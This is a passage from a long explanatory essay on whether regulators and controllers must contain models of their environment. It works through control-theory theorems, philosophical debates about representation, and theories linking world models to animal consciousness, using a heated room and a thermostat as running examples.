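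The coin-tossing regulator is a counterexample to the paper's title, since it regulates perfectly although its actions are not a function of the weather. Conant and Ashby concede this in their comments on the proof, calling such regulators "unnecessarily complex". *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) credits the mathematician John Baez and John Wentworth with noticing, in blog posts from 2016 and 2021 respectively, that the proof therefore does not establish the title's claim. Thobani also questions the word "simplest", because a regulator without random variation may be harder to build than one with some.

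### How little it takes to be a model

*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) raises the more serious objection that the proof assumes perfect knowledge of the system's state, since it lets the regulator respond to that state directly. A device that merely copies its input to its output would then count as a model. In the room with two heaters, an outdoor thermometer and a list of three entries are enough.

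In Thobani's even simpler example, a golfer putts on ground that slopes so that the ball rolls into the hole whatever the angle of the putter. The simplest optimal regulator keeps the putter at one arbitrary angle, say 63 degrees. That constant angle is still a function of the hole's position, so the putter is a model of where the hole is by the theorem's definition. Conant and Ashby anticipated this kind of problem. Before giving their own definition, they remark that so many definitions of isomorphism are available that one could make practically any such claim true by adjusting them.

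Wentworth then works out what would force a regulator to store a model in a fuller sense. Information arrives in two batches, and the second can change which task the regulator faces. The regulator must choose what to store from the first batch, then act using only that stored information and the second batch. It should store as little as it can without making any decision worse. If the possible tasks are varied enough, the stored information has to be equivalent to the probability of each state of the system given the first batch. The tasks are varied enough if, for any two different sets of probabilities, at least one task has a different best action.

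Suppose a robot sees a person walk behind a pillar and learns its task only afterwards. If its only possible task is to brake when the person is probably within two metres, it can store a single yes or no. If it may have to follow the person, keep away from them or meet them on the other side, it needs the probability of each position, which a Kalman filter stores as an estimate and a variance. The thermostat doesn't need to store such probabilities, because its task never changes and it gets a new reading every second.

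Wentworth's post also covers imperfect knowledge, by letting the regulator act on probabilities instead of the true state. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* uses the same setting and lets chance affect the outcome too.

### The internal model principle in a heated room

In 1976, the control theorists Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published a related result about feedback controllers, the internal model principle. The PI program from the first section illustrates it.

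That program's integral term had settled at 2,000 watts with the outside temperature at 0 °C. Suppose the outside temperature suddenly drops to −5 °C. At 20 °C the room now loses 100 × 25 = 2,500 watts, so it begins to cool and the integral term grows. The room temperature reaches a low of 19.3 °C after about 24 minutes. After four hours it is back within 0.03 degrees of the setpoint, and the integral term has reached 2,489 watts, on its way to 2,500. The controller has compensated for the colder weather without a sensor for the outside temperature. Proportional control alone would let the room settle at 15.8 °C.

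Roughly, the principle is that if a controller receives only the error and still completely cancels every disturbance of a given kind, it must contain something that can generate the disturbance's pattern on its own. For constant disturbances, this can be as simple as the integral of the error, a stored number that doesn't change while the error is zero.

Some other disturbances require a more complex controller to cancel them completely. If the air outside gets colder by one degree every hour, the room needs another 100 watts of heat every hour. The integral term can grow only while there is an error, so with the same gains the room stays 0.2 degrees too cold for as long as the air outside keeps cooling. A second integral, which adds up the first, would remove the error. If the air outside swings smoothly between −5 and 5 °C once a day, the PI program lets the room swing by about a quarter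 of a degree either side of 20. To cancel that completely, the controller would need an internal oscillator with a period of 24 hours. It would then keep varying the heat in step with day and night even if its thermometer stuck at 20 °C, so the oscillator begins to look like a model of the daily cycle.

Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, set out what a general version of the principle has to assume:

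- The environment changes by its own rules, and neither the controller nor the plant affects it. This suits the weather.
- The controller succeeds. Wherever the whole system starts, it ends up in the target states and stays there.
- Once the system is on target, the controller runs by itself, so its present state alone determines its next one. The integral does this, since it stays constant at zero error.
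- Once everything has settled, each state of the environment goes with exactly one state of the whole system. In the heated room, the temperature is then 20 °C and the integral term is 100 × (20 − outside temperature) watts.

Under these assumptions the controller is a model of the environment, in the sense that a mapping links their states and continues to hold as those states change. For the room, the mapping takes −5 °C to 2,500 watts, 0 °C to 2,000 and 5 °C to 1,500. Baltieri and colleagues think the requirement that the controller run by itself is strong, because a controller that has to keep reacting to noise cannot meet it. They also find the one-to-one match between the environment and the whole system hard to justify in practice. A commenter on *The Internal Model Principle*, an explanation of the result on the forum LessWrong, objects that the theorem as presented there seems to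 assume its conclusion. The person who replied largely agrees, and adds that Wonham was interested in showing that real controllers satisfy the assumptions.

Thobani accepts the mathematics but disputes the definition of a model. He describes a bicycle's suspension spring on bumpy ground that gradually levels out. The height of the ground fixes the length of the spring, and the two change in the same pattern, so the spring satisfies the definition. But the spring gets all its information from the ground at that moment. Nobody could take it off the bicycle and use it to predict the ground ahead, and the spring makes no use of the correspondence. Thobani argues that requiring a model to work without such constant contact would not fix the definition. He imagines a rock that the first wave of the day either throws up the beach or drags to the seabed. High and low waves alternate, so the rock's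 position and its radioactive decay, which serves as a clock, together determine the height of every later wave. Under the definition, the rock is a model of the sea. He concludes that a genuine model has to make predictions that an agent can use to guide its actions.

By that standard, the 2,500 watts has one advantage over the spring and the rock, because the program uses the number every second to set the heater. But the number doesn't help predict anything else, such as how fast the room would cool with the heater off. It is a separate question whether the number stands for anything, and if so, what.

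Baltieri and colleagues also connect the principle with state estimation by showing that whenever a controller is a model in this sense, one can interpret it as holding beliefs about the environment and updating them consistently. These beliefs are crude because each is a set of possibilities without probabilities, no two of them overlap, and the updates make no real use of observations. The result resembles a Kalman filter that makes predictions but never corrects them. The mapping that makes the controller a model is part of the designer's description of the whole system, so it need not be a mechanism inside the controller.

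### Reading beliefs into a thermostat

Virgo and colleagues, including all four people who wrote that analysis, drop the extra assumptions. Their theorem covers every good regulator, but under it, whether a regulator has a model depends partly on how someone chooses to describe the regulator.

A simplified thermostat can show how the theorem works. The room's temperature is a whole number of degrees, and at each time step it rises by one if the heater is on and falls by one if the heater is off. The program stores one bit, which it sets to ON at a reading of 19 or below and to OFF at 21 or above. At 20, it leaves the bit unchanged.

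Virgo and colleagues begin by treating the agent and the environment as two coupled machines. The agent's state determines its action. The environment responds by changing its own state and sending back a sensor reading, and the agent updates its state from that reading. Together, the two machines form a closed system, so the present pair of states determines the next pair:

| Bit now | Room now | Next reading | Next bit |
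|---|---|---|---|
| ON | 19 | 20 | ON |
| ON | 20 | 21 | OFF |
| OFF | 21 | 20 | OFF |
| OFF | 20 | 19 | ON |

Next, an observer decides which pairs count as good, in this case all those with the room between 19 and 21 degrees. A regulating set is a non-empty collection of good pairs that the system never leaves once inside. The four pairs in the table form one, because each leads to the next and the last leads back to the first. An agent is a good regulator if at least one regulating set exists.

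The observer derives the belief map from this set by collecting, for each state of the agent, the states of the environment that go with it. ON goes with 19 and 20, so the observer can say that a thermostat in the state ON believes the room is at 19 or 20 degrees. In the state OFF, it believes the room is at 20 or 21.

These count as beliefs only if they change as a careful person's would. Someone who knows that the room is at 19 or 20 and turns on the heater can infer that it will next be at 20 or 21. If the thermometer then reads 21, they can rule out 20. The thermostat switches to OFF at this reading, and its new belief is "20 or 21". This is less precise than it could be, but it is still true, and the loss of precision is acceptable because Virgo and colleagues allow a reasoner to forget things. If the thermometer reads 20 instead, the thermostat stays at ON and its belief remains "19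 or 20", which is also true.

According to the theorem, an agent keeps the system within the good set if and only if the beliefs read off in this way update consistently, include at least one belief that isn't empty, and never allow for a state outside the goals that the observer has given it. The regulator need not be optimal, or run by itself when it is on target. The theorem also applies to an organism that regulates its own body temperature, and the model is still a model of the organism's surroundings. The theorem assumes a world without randomness that moves in discrete steps, and Virgo and colleagues say that extending it to random processes is not straightforward.

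The proof takes only a few lines because "the system never leaves this set" and "the beliefs update consistently" are the same condition in different notation. The theorem therefore shows that an agent can be described in terms of beliefs wherever regulation succeeds, but it doesn't reveal any mechanism inside the agent.

Virgo and colleagues apply the theorem to a doorstop, which has one state, no sensors and no moving parts, and holds the door open just by being there. By the theorem, one can interpret the doorstop as having a model of the door and everything around it. But that model consists of a single, unchanging belief that the world is in one of the states in which the door stays open, and this remains true for as long as the doorstop works. Virgo and colleagues call such a model trivial and see little reason to take it seriously. They contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change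 with every clue and witness. They don't offer a scale between the two, but the thermostat must be close to the doorstop, since it can only alternate between two overlapping beliefs.

The observer chooses where the agent ends and its environment begins, what the agent is supposed to achieve, and which regulating set explains its success. These choices affect the result. If the observer accepts any temperature from 18 to 22, the simplified thermostat has a regulating set of eight pairs, in which ON means "18 to 21" and OFF means "19 to 22". The old set of four pairs still qualifies. So the same program in the same room has two different sets of beliefs, and nothing in the program makes one of them correct. The observer also supplies the knowledge that the heater warms the room, which is needed to find the regulating set but isn't stated anywhere in the program.

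Virgo and colleagues accept all this. They hold that the model depends on the observer as much as on the system, although the patterns that make the interpretation possible are real. Their notion of a model would be an awkward basis for claims about consciousness, since whether a thermostat feels anything presumably does not depend on who describes it.

### Agents with many goals

A thermostat has one goal, and Wentworth's argument suggests that a controller needs a model when its goals vary. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a result of this kind without assuming anything about how the agent stores information.

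Their agent is a policy, a rule that gives an action for every goal and every history of events. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. A goal's depth, *n*, is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The agent's probability of success only has to be at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible probability, on every goal up to depth *n*.

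The method is to offer the agent a choice between two goals and see which it picks. Suppose a lever opens a hatch on 70% of pulls, and a questioner wants to find out this figure. The questioner asks the agent to press either a green button and then open the hatch more than 50 times in 100 pulls, or a red button and then open it at most 50 times. A competent agent presses green. The questioner raises the threshold above 50 and asks again, and somewhere around 70 the agent switches to red. The questioner has now learned roughly how often the lever opens the hatch from the agent's choices alone.

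Richens and colleagues show that an algorithm can recover the probability *P* of every transition in the environment in this way, with an error of at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) )

For a transition with a probability of one half and an agent with *δ* = 0.1, the bound on the error is 0.24 at a goal depth of 11, 0.07 at 101 and 0.02 at 1,001. Even an agent that often fails must encode an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals. Rare transitions are an exception, because the error can be large compared with *P*. In the experiments, the recovered models improved as the agents learned to handle deeper goals, and the method still worked for agents that violated the competence assumption.

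The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that its rules never change, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the agent sees everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) drops the last assumption and shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough.

This is the best support so far for the idea that competence requires a model, but it concerns the information in a policy, not how the agent works. If a predictive controller looks up its actions in a large enough table of stored answers, someone could recover the model from the table, even though the program never simulates anything.

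Richens and colleagues also prove that the result does not hold for agents that consider only the next step. Such an agent may choose the best action for every goal it can reach in one step, yet reveal nothing useful about the probabilities. Its choice shows that one lever is more likely than another to open the hatch, but it would make the same choice whether the chances were 60% and 40% or 90% and 10%.

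### Getting by without a model

The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described some simple imaginary robots in his book *Vehicles* (1984). One has two light sensors at the front and two driven wheels at the back. A wire connects each sensor to the wheel on the opposite side, and more light makes that wheel turn faster. A lamp on the left excites the left sensor more, so the right wheel speeds up and the vehicle turns left, towards the lamp. If each wire runs to the wheel on its own side, the vehicle turns away. Someone watching might well call the first vehicle aggressive and the second timid, but neither has any memory. Virgo and colleagues put machines of this kind somewhere between the doorstop and the detective.

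Rodney Brooks built robots at MIT in the 1980s on a similar principle. His essay "Intelligence without representation" argues, as Richens and colleagues summarise it, that the world is its own best model, so a robot can keep sensing the world instead of storing a description of it. His group's robot Herbert collected empty drink cans from offices. The part of its program that drove it up to a can sent no message to the arm, which started to reach when it detected that the wheels had stopped. The robot's position served in place of a stored record that a can was in front of it. But when Maja Matarić, in the same laboratory, wanted a robot that could return to places it had visited, she gave it a map of landmarks.

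Catching a ball looks like a task that must require prediction, since the fielder has to reach the landing point before the ball does. The physicist Seville Chapman pointed out in 1968 that it need not. Suppose a ball flies straight towards a fielder, with a horizontal speed *v* and a total flight time *T*. Without air resistance, its height after *t* seconds is ½*gt*(*T* − *t*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, and its horizontal distance from the landing point is *v*(*T* − *t*). For a fielder already at that point, the tangent of the angle at which the ball appears above the ground is the height divided by the distance:

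tan *θ* = *gt* / 2*v*

So the tangent rises at a constant rate. For a fielder in the wrong place, it doesn't. These are the values for a ball that travels 45 m in three seconds:

| Seconds | 5 m too far forward | At the landing point | 5 m too far back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| 1.0 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| 1.5 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| 2.0 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| 2.5 | 2.45 | 0.82 | 0.49 |

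If the tangent of the ball's elevation angle is rising at an increasing rate, the fielder should run back, and if the rise is slowing down, the fielder should run forward. This is a control loop whose error is the acceleration of the tangent. It needs no stored value for gravity, the ball's speed or the landing point. It does need the ball in view, so it fails if the fielder loses the ball in the sun.

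Such rules can match the best strategy for catching a ball. In *Catching Heuristics Are Optimal Control Policies* (2016), Boris Belousov and colleagues calculated the best strategy for a simulated catcher with noisy vision and a reaction delay. It matched the known gaze rules when the catcher had enough time to keep watching the ball, but became predictive when the flight was shorter, the delay longer or the vision noisier. Belousov and colleagues needed a model of the ball to calculate this, but a catcher can follow the gaze rules without one. Two catchers could run the same path, one by simulating the ball's flight and the other by watching an angle, so success alone would not show which method a catcher used.

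### What this means for a thermostat

Conant and Ashby's theorem covers only regulators that make the outcome vary as little as possible. An ordinary thermostat is not one of them, because it lets the room's temperature swing by a degree, and a relay that switched more often would hold it steadier. Conant and Ashby also call regulation that waits for an error "primitive", and a thermostat has to wait because it has no sensor for the cause. They contrast this with regulation that responds to the cause. For example, a cow in a stream of ice-cold air starts producing heat when its skin senses the cold, before its blood has cooled.

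The internal model principle applies to the PI program but not to the on/off one. Even while the room is within its permitted range, the thermometer reading determines whether the on/off program's bit changes from ON to OFF, so the controller never runs by itself. Richens and colleagues' result applies only to agents with many goals that take several steps. Only the theorem of Virgo and colleagues applies to the on/off thermostat, and by its standard a doorstop has a model too. None of these results shows that a thermostat has or needs a world model.

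People who say that a thermostat has an implicit model of its room often mean only that its rule suits the room. The rule "if the room is too cold, close the relay" works because the relay controls a heater, and a half-degree margin works because the thermometer's noise is smaller than that. The designer chose the rule knowing these facts, but the program cannot use them for anything else or adjust its rule if they change. Suppose an electrician connects the relay to an air conditioner by mistake. On a cold day the program closes the relay, the room gets colder, and the program keeps the relay closed. A controller that stored the relay's effect as a number, and corrected that number from temperature readings, could detect that closing the relay now cools the room.

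## When does a stored number represent something in the world?

When the air outside stays at −5 °C, the integral term in the PI heating program settles at 2,500 watts. Colder weather gives a higher number and milder weather a lower one, so it is tempting to say that the number represents the temperature outside. But suppose it is 0 °C outside and someone has left a window open, so that the room loses 125 watts per degree instead of 100. At 20 °C the room then loses 125 × 20 = 2,500 watts, and the integral term settles at 2,500 again. Other situations lead to the same number:

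| Outside | Heat loss per degree | Heater | Integral term |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 °C | 100 W | normal | 2,500 W |
| 0 °C | 125 W (window open) | normal | 2,500 W |
| 10 °C | 250 W (outside door open) | normal | 2,500 W |
| 0 °C | 100 W | worn, supplies 80% of the power requested | 2,500 W |

The way the integral term changes over time does little to distinguish colder weather from an open window. An hour after the outdoor temperature drops from 0 to −5 °C, the term has risen from 2,000 to 2,271 watts. If someone opens the window instead, it rises to 2,264 watts in the same time.

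If the number represents the outside temperature, it is wrong in every row but the top one. If it represents the room's heat loss, it is wrong only when the heater is worn. If it represents the request that will hold the room at its setpoint, it is right in all four rows, but it is then more like an instruction to the heater than a description. Or perhaps it represents nothing, and is just one of the causal steps between the thermometer and the heater. The way the program uses the number doesn't determine which interpretation is correct, because in every row the program adds the number to the proportional term and sends the total to the heater.

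The differences matter when the task changes. If the occupants turn the dial down to 15 °C, the room needs 2,000 watts in the cold weather but only 1,875 with the window open. The PI program reaches either figure by responding to errors as they occur. A program that stored the outside temperature and the heat loss as two separate numbers could calculate the right figure at once, if it had the right pair. It could test which pair was right by switching off the heater for half an hour. The room would cool to 10.2 °C in the cold weather and to 10.7 °C with the window open.

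### The arms of Watt's governor

Philosophers have argued over a similar question about an older machine, James Watt's governor, which holds a steam engine at a steady speed. The engine's flywheel turns an upright spindle that carries two hinged arms, each with a metal ball at the end. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing out and rise, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When the engine slows, the arms drop and the valve opens. The machine has no program, but the angle of its arms rises and falls with the engine's speed, much as the integral term rises and falls with the cold.

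In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder offered the governor as an example of how a mind might work without representations. He contrasted it with an imaginary computer that would do the same job by repeatedly measuring the speed, comparing it with the desired speed, calculating a correction and adjusting the valve. Van Gelder thought it misleading to call the arm angle a representation of the engine's speed, though the description is natural, and he gave four reasons. William Bechtel answered each of them three years later in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*.

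Van Gelder pointed out that standard explanations of the governor never mention representations, so the idea seems unnecessary for explaining it. Bechtel replied that these explanations use the idea without the word. The speed of a flywheel cannot open or close a valve directly. Watt added the spindle and arms to convert the speed into a form that could operate the valve, and anyone explaining the governor to a puzzled listener would begin with how the arms register the speed.

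Van Gelder also argued that a correlation between the arms' angle and the engine's speed would not be enough to make one represent the other. Bechtel agrees, but says that a representation also needs a user, and that the valve is the user here. Van Gelder denied that the two are even properly correlated, because the arms lag behind the engine whenever its speed is changing. Bechtel sees no problem in this, since a representation can be late or wrong. He borrows the philosopher Ruth Millikan's example of an alarm built to detect radiation leaks in a place that never has one. Every alarm it gives is false, but each still represents a leak because the device's purpose is to detect leaks.

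Van Gelder put most weight on his remaining reason, which is that the engine's speed and the arm angle continuously determine each other. He thought this relationship was too subtle to describe as one thing standing for another. But Bechtel thinks a state can stand for something and also help to change it.

I think Bechtel wins on most of these points, but at a price.

On Bechtel's account, a state needs only something to represent and a part that uses it, so very simple devices qualify. The integral term is used by the line of code that sets the heater. An hour after the weather turns cold, the term's 2,271 watts would correspond to an outdoor temperature of −2.7 °C, which Bechtel could call a delayed representation. But a purpose like that of Millikan's alarm doesn't settle what the number represents. Engineers add an integral term to remove the leftover error whatever its cause, so its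 purpose doesn't favour the weather over the window.

Tonneau suggests that van Gelder and Bechtel reached opposite conclusions because they meant different things by "representation". Bechtel partly accepts this. He calls the governor's representations very low-level and allows that van Gelder may have been rejecting only higher-level ones, such as the concepts and diagrams people use to reason about things that are not present.

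### Detectors and maps

The philosopher William Ramsey proposes a stricter standard in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007). He asks theories of the mind to explain what makes a state a representation, and calls this the job description challenge. *Representations gone mental* (Morgan 2013) illustrates the challenge with kidneys. Suppose a physiologist says that kidneys use representations to filter blood, and then describes the tubes and hormones involved. A listener could accept every detail and still ask what makes any of it a representation. To do the job of a representation, a state must be about something, be capable of being wrong about it, and have its effects partly because of what it is about. The theory must also explain how the state does this without a little person inside to interpret it.

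Ramsey thinks detectors fail the challenge. A detector, which he calls a receptor, is a state that reliably responds to some condition and triggers a suitable effect. In an old-fashioned thermostat, a strip made of two metals bends as the room cools and closes a circuit. Some cells in a frog's retina fire when a small dark shape moves across the frog's view, and the frog snaps at it. Ramsey compares such states to the firing pin of a gun, which reliably moves when someone pulls the trigger and sets off the cartridge. We can explain what the pin does without saying that it represents the trigger.

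He does accept structural representations, which stand for something because relations among their parts mirror relations among the parts of that thing. On a street map, the symbol for the church lies between the symbols for the station and the river because the church lies between the station and the river. A traveller can therefore use the map to work out a route that nobody has ever described. Object tracks also have this feature. If the robot's program stores one person's distance as 5.3 m and another's as 7.5 m, the difference of 2.2 m matches the gap between the two people, and the program can use it to calculate whether the robot would fit through.

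Resemblance is too common to be enough for representation. Morgan points out that a subway map may share its pattern of connections with some group of neurons in a reader's brain, but it does not represent them. Ramsey answers that what a scientist is trying to explain determines what is being modelled. Morgan objects that the maps in rats' brains would then have had no definite content until someone studied rats. (The theorem of Virgo and colleagues similarly depends on an observer.) Morgan finds more promise in conditions like those of the psychologist Randy Gallistel, who requires that the thing represented causes changes in the representation, and that the representation guides behaviour towards that thing.

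But it is hard to exclude detectors under those conditions. The thermostat's strip takes shapes whose order matches the order of temperatures, the temperature causes the shape, and the shape controls the heating. Morgan concludes that structural representations and receptors are the same thing. He argues that they seem different only because people tacitly think of structural representations as the mental models involved in memory and imagination.

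Gregory Nirshberg and Lawrence Shapiro reach a similar conclusion with a series of springs. Imagine a scale whose spring stretches by one centimetre for each whole gram, so that its length mirrors weight coarsely. Other springs in the series are coarser still, responding only to steps of two grams, then four, and so on. The last spring does nothing until the load reaches 100 kg. This spring is a switch, which is a plain detector, yet the springs did not stop mirroring weight at any point in the series. Nirshberg and Shapiro therefore call a detector a limiting case of a structural representation, which means the two differ only in degree.

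Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, defend the distinction by asking what would happen if someone scrambled the structure. In an ordinary thermostat, the strip's shape at 33 °C is closer to its shape at 34 °C than to its shape at 17 °C. If someone altered the strip so that its shape at 33 °C was closer to the one at 17 °C, the thermostat would work as well as before, provided that each shape still switched the furnace correctly. The strip's shapes do resemble temperatures in how they are ordered, but the thermostat doesn't depend on that resemblance. Someone using a map does depend on its resemblance to the streets, and would get lost if the streets on the map were scrambled.

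Nirshberg and Shapiro reply that the altered strip may still have the right structure for anyone who knows how the thermostat reads it. They imagine a grid of cells in which the active ones form a square. If the cells are rearranged into a single row, the active ones no longer look like a square, but a system that reads the cells in the right order still gets all the information about the square.

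A programmer could store each wattage in the integral term under an arbitrary code, so that the codes for 2,000 and 2,001 had nothing in common. The addition in each cycle would then produce nonsense, unless the programmer also rewrote it to follow the code, which would restore the old order in another form. The program uses that order every time it adds to the total, so the resemblance affects how the program works, unlike the resemblance in the strip. But the resemblance has only one dimension, from less heat to more, so nothing in the number corresponds separately to the weather, the window and the heater. Maley, in *Structural Representation is Analog Representation*, regards structural representations as analog and notes that typical examples, such as a liquid thermometer, are often one-dimensional too.

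Gładziejewski and Miłkowski have another argument, which I find harder to dismiss.

Control can come from the surroundings or from processes inside a system. Someone who crosses a city by habit, turning left at the church and right at the second crossing, only reacts to the streets. If a newcomer follows satellite navigation instead, the turns depend on what happens inside the navigation system. That system can also work out a route for next week, or one that nobody will ever take, when there is nothing present to react to. A detector cannot be used this way because it only responds to what is there.

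Some who accept this still think detectors represent something. Artiga (2026) describes a liberal camp that counts them as genuine representations, and opponents who object that this makes representation trivial. Even Miłkowski, in *Szaleństwo, a nie metoda*, argues against his former co-author's strong claim that only structural representations are genuine.

### Standing in for an absent signal

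The philosopher Rick Grush built a theory of representation on this kind of independence. He started from the control of movement. Signals from a moving arm arrive at the brain too late to guide a very fast reach. The same problem affects machines. If a robot arm moves at one metre per second and its position readings arrive 0.2 seconds late, each reading is off by 20 cm.

Grush's solution is an emulator, a process that receives a copy of each command sent to the arm and calculates what the sensor readings should be. The controller can use these predicted readings at once and correct them when the real ones arrive. Morgan notes that "emulator" is in effect Grush's name for a forward model, and that such models are common in the neuroscience of movement. A forward model predicts the next state from the present state and a proposed action. Grush also proposed that people imagine moving by running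 the brain's emulators without driving the muscles.

With Andy Clark, he turned the idea into a criterion in *Towards a Cognitive Robotics* (1999). A system has representations in the full sense if some identifiable inner state or process has the job of standing in for something else and can keep doing so when its link to that thing is cut. To test a controller, one can disconnect its sensor and check whether any inner state still stands in for what the sensor was measuring.

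Suppose the thermostat's thermometer sticks at 19.4 °C. The program keeps the heater on, and with the air outside at 0 °C the room climbs towards 30 °C. Nothing in the program changes as the room warms, so it has no other estimate of the room's temperature to use in place of the stuck reading.

The integral term is a harder case. When the thermometer is stuck, the stored number can seem to stand in for the cold outside, though it is mostly a value that nothing has yet disturbed. If the thermometer sticks at exactly 20.0 °C, the error stays at zero and the number stays at 2,500 watts. The room's temperature also stays the same as long as the weather and the window don't change. But if the air outside warms from −5 to 5 °C, the number doesn't change and the room ends up at 30 °C. If the thermometer sticks at 19.9 °C instead, the number rises by 50 watts every hour, whatever the weather does.

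A defender could answer that a constant is the correct prediction when conditions are constant. This is partly convincing, and more so for the controller with a 24-hour oscillator, which follows the daily cycle of outside temperature even when its thermometer is stuck. But that controller cannot run the oscillator ahead to predict how much heat the room will need tomorrow.

A robot's track of a person easily qualifies as a representation, since the robot keeps updating it and steering by it while the person is hidden behind a pillar. The track can also be wrong about where the person is. If the person stops behind the pillar to tie a shoe, the robot heads for a place where nobody is, and the next sensor reading reveals the error.

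The puzzle of the open window still partly applies to a track. Suppose two people are behind the pillar, and when one comes out, the program attaches that person's reading to the other person's track. The track could now be about the person still behind the pillar, and wrong about where they are, or about the person who came out, and right. There may be nothing in the program that settles which. Still, the candidates are two people in a corridor, whereas for the integral term they include the weather, a window and a worn heater.

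Morgan argues that even plants, which few people credit with minds, have structural representations. Many plants have a daily clock that keeps running for days in constant darkness and helps them prepare for dawn. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski add that, to count as a representation, a process that runs by itself must also resemble what it stands for, and the system must succeed because of the resemblance. A plant's clock seems to meet those conditions too. Morgan concludes that structural representations may be genuine representations, but that explaining memory and imagination will take a richer idea of what makes a representation mental.

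### Beliefs as a useful description

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, approached the matter from the other end. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he held that even a thermostat can have beliefs. It has about three: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is all right. For McCarthy, ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It is useful when it helps someone understand, predict, repair or improve the machine. He admitted that nobody needs beliefs to understand a thermostat, and thought them most useful for machines whose workings are largely unknown. He included the simple case for the sake of the general theory, much as mathematicians include 0 and 1 among the numbers. (His claim is about belief, unlike David Chalmers's suggestion that a thermostat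 might have some very simple experience.)

Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. He held the related view that anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and well is a believer, and that there is no further fact about whether it *really* believes.

John Searle objected to such a view in 1980. He argued that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats do not, so a theory that gives beliefs to both has gone wrong. How useful a description is also depends on who uses it. A guest who has never seen the heating program may find it useful to think that it "wants" the room at 20 °C, while the engineer who wrote it can predict what it will do from the code. If representation were only a matter of useful description, the line between controllers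 that represent the world and those that don't would not be a fact about the machines themselves.

In "True Believers" (1981), Dennett pointed out that the states of a simple thermostat could just as well be about something else, since someone could use the same device to regulate a different system. He then imagined giving it an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear so that someone can tell it how cold it is, and enough knowledge of geography to work out that Winnipeg is cold in December. With each addition, fewer situations fit its internal states, and it becomes harder to move the device to another job without its states changing in response. Dennett saw no particular moment in this process when the thermostat starts to represent the world.

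The heated room supports Dennett's view on a small scale. An outdoor thermometer would separate the rows of the table at −5, 0 and 10 °C. A meter on the heater would separate the two rows at 0 °C, because a worn heater supplies 2,000 watts and a normal one 2,500. With both sensors, a program could be in a different state for each of the four situations. So on Dennett's view we can still measure how narrowly a system's states and its surroundings constrain each other, but there is no sharp line, which is a problem for anyone who needs one to separate conscious systems from the rest.

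### What else uses the number

In "The Mind as a Control System" (1993), the philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman sees the beginnings of belief and desire in a thermostat. The bend of its metal strip is like a belief because it changes to fit the room's temperature, and the dial setting is like a desire because the heater changes the room to fit it. But these are only two states with one simple relation between them, and Sloman did not think that feedback of this kind goes far towards making a mind.

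Sloman thought a system's architecture matters more, meaning its different parts, what each does and how they affect one another. In his view, a mind has many control loops running at once. Some supervise others, several share the same eyes and hands, and they store facts and goals in many different forms. He conjectured that getting this organisation right matters more than the choice of mechanism, such as neurons or symbols. An oil refinery with a thousand separate PI loops would have plenty of feedback but very little of this organisation. He expected the range of possible designs to contain many separate breaks, each with its own consequences, rather than one dividing line between systems with minds and systems without.

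On this approach, whether the 2,500 watts represents something depends on how the rest of the program uses it. The robot's estimate of a person's position is available to the parts that plan a path, reject collisions and search the map, while the integral term has only one use. Suppose an engineer adds an outdoor thermometer and a few lines of code that divide the integral term by the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures. On the day at −5 °C, the result is 2,500 / 25 = 100 watts per degree, which is normal for the room. On the day at 0 °C, it is 2,500 / 20 = 125, and the program displays a warning that a window is open. With a worn heater at 0 °C, the result is also 125, so the program displays the warning even though every window is shut. The original program had no state that could be wrong about a window, but with the added code, the same stored number contributes to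 an error about one.

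## Why do some theories of animal consciousness require a model of the surroundings?

The robots and heating programs described so far keep track of their surroundings because people designed them to. Animals that move about have to solve many of the same problems, and some biologists and philosophers think that consciousness began as part of the solution. On this account, an animal's model of its surroundings gives it a point of view, and without such a model it has no experience.

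### A world that stays still

When someone turns their head to the right, everything they can see slides to the left, but the room doesn't seem to move. In *The liabilities of mobility* (2005), the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker points out that consciousness presents a stable world to act in. It leaves out the calculations that keep this world stable while the eyes, head and body move, and the thousands of muscle movements that carry out a decision. From this, Merker infers that consciousness arose to help mobile animals with central brains decide what to do.

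Such an animal has to tell the changes it causes from changes in the world. One method uses an efference copy, which Vallortigara (2021), in *The Efference Copy Signal as a Key Mechanism for Consciousness*, describes as a carbon copy of the movement command that goes to the sensory parts of the brain. The brain can use the copy to predict how the movement will change what the eyes receive, and then subtract:

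change in the world = observed shift − predicted shift

If a fly turns 40° to the right, everything distant should slide 40° to the left across its view. If one dark shape slides 47°, it has moved 7° by itself and may be a predator. When a gust of wind turns the fly, there is no motor command to copy, so the fly predicts no shift, but the whole scene still slides. Trees and rocks rarely move together, so a shift that everything shares is good evidence that the fly itself has turned.

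The animal also has to choose which of its needs to meet first. If there is water two metres to the left and food ten metres to the right, the better choice depends on how thirsty and hungry it is, how far away each thing is and what lies in between. To judge the distances, it must already have subtracted the effects of its own motion from what it senses, and whichever way it goes will change what it senses next. Merker proposes that a single model centred on the body solves these problems together. *The efference cascade, consciousness, and its self* (Merker, 2013) describes the model's content as a "global best estimate" of the animal's present sensory, motivational and motor circumstances.

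He thinks the model could be quite small. He cites a calculation that everything a person sees with one eye, in black and white and at full sharpness, amounts to about 164,000 pixels. From this he estimates that a few million neurons could hold the contents of all the senses.

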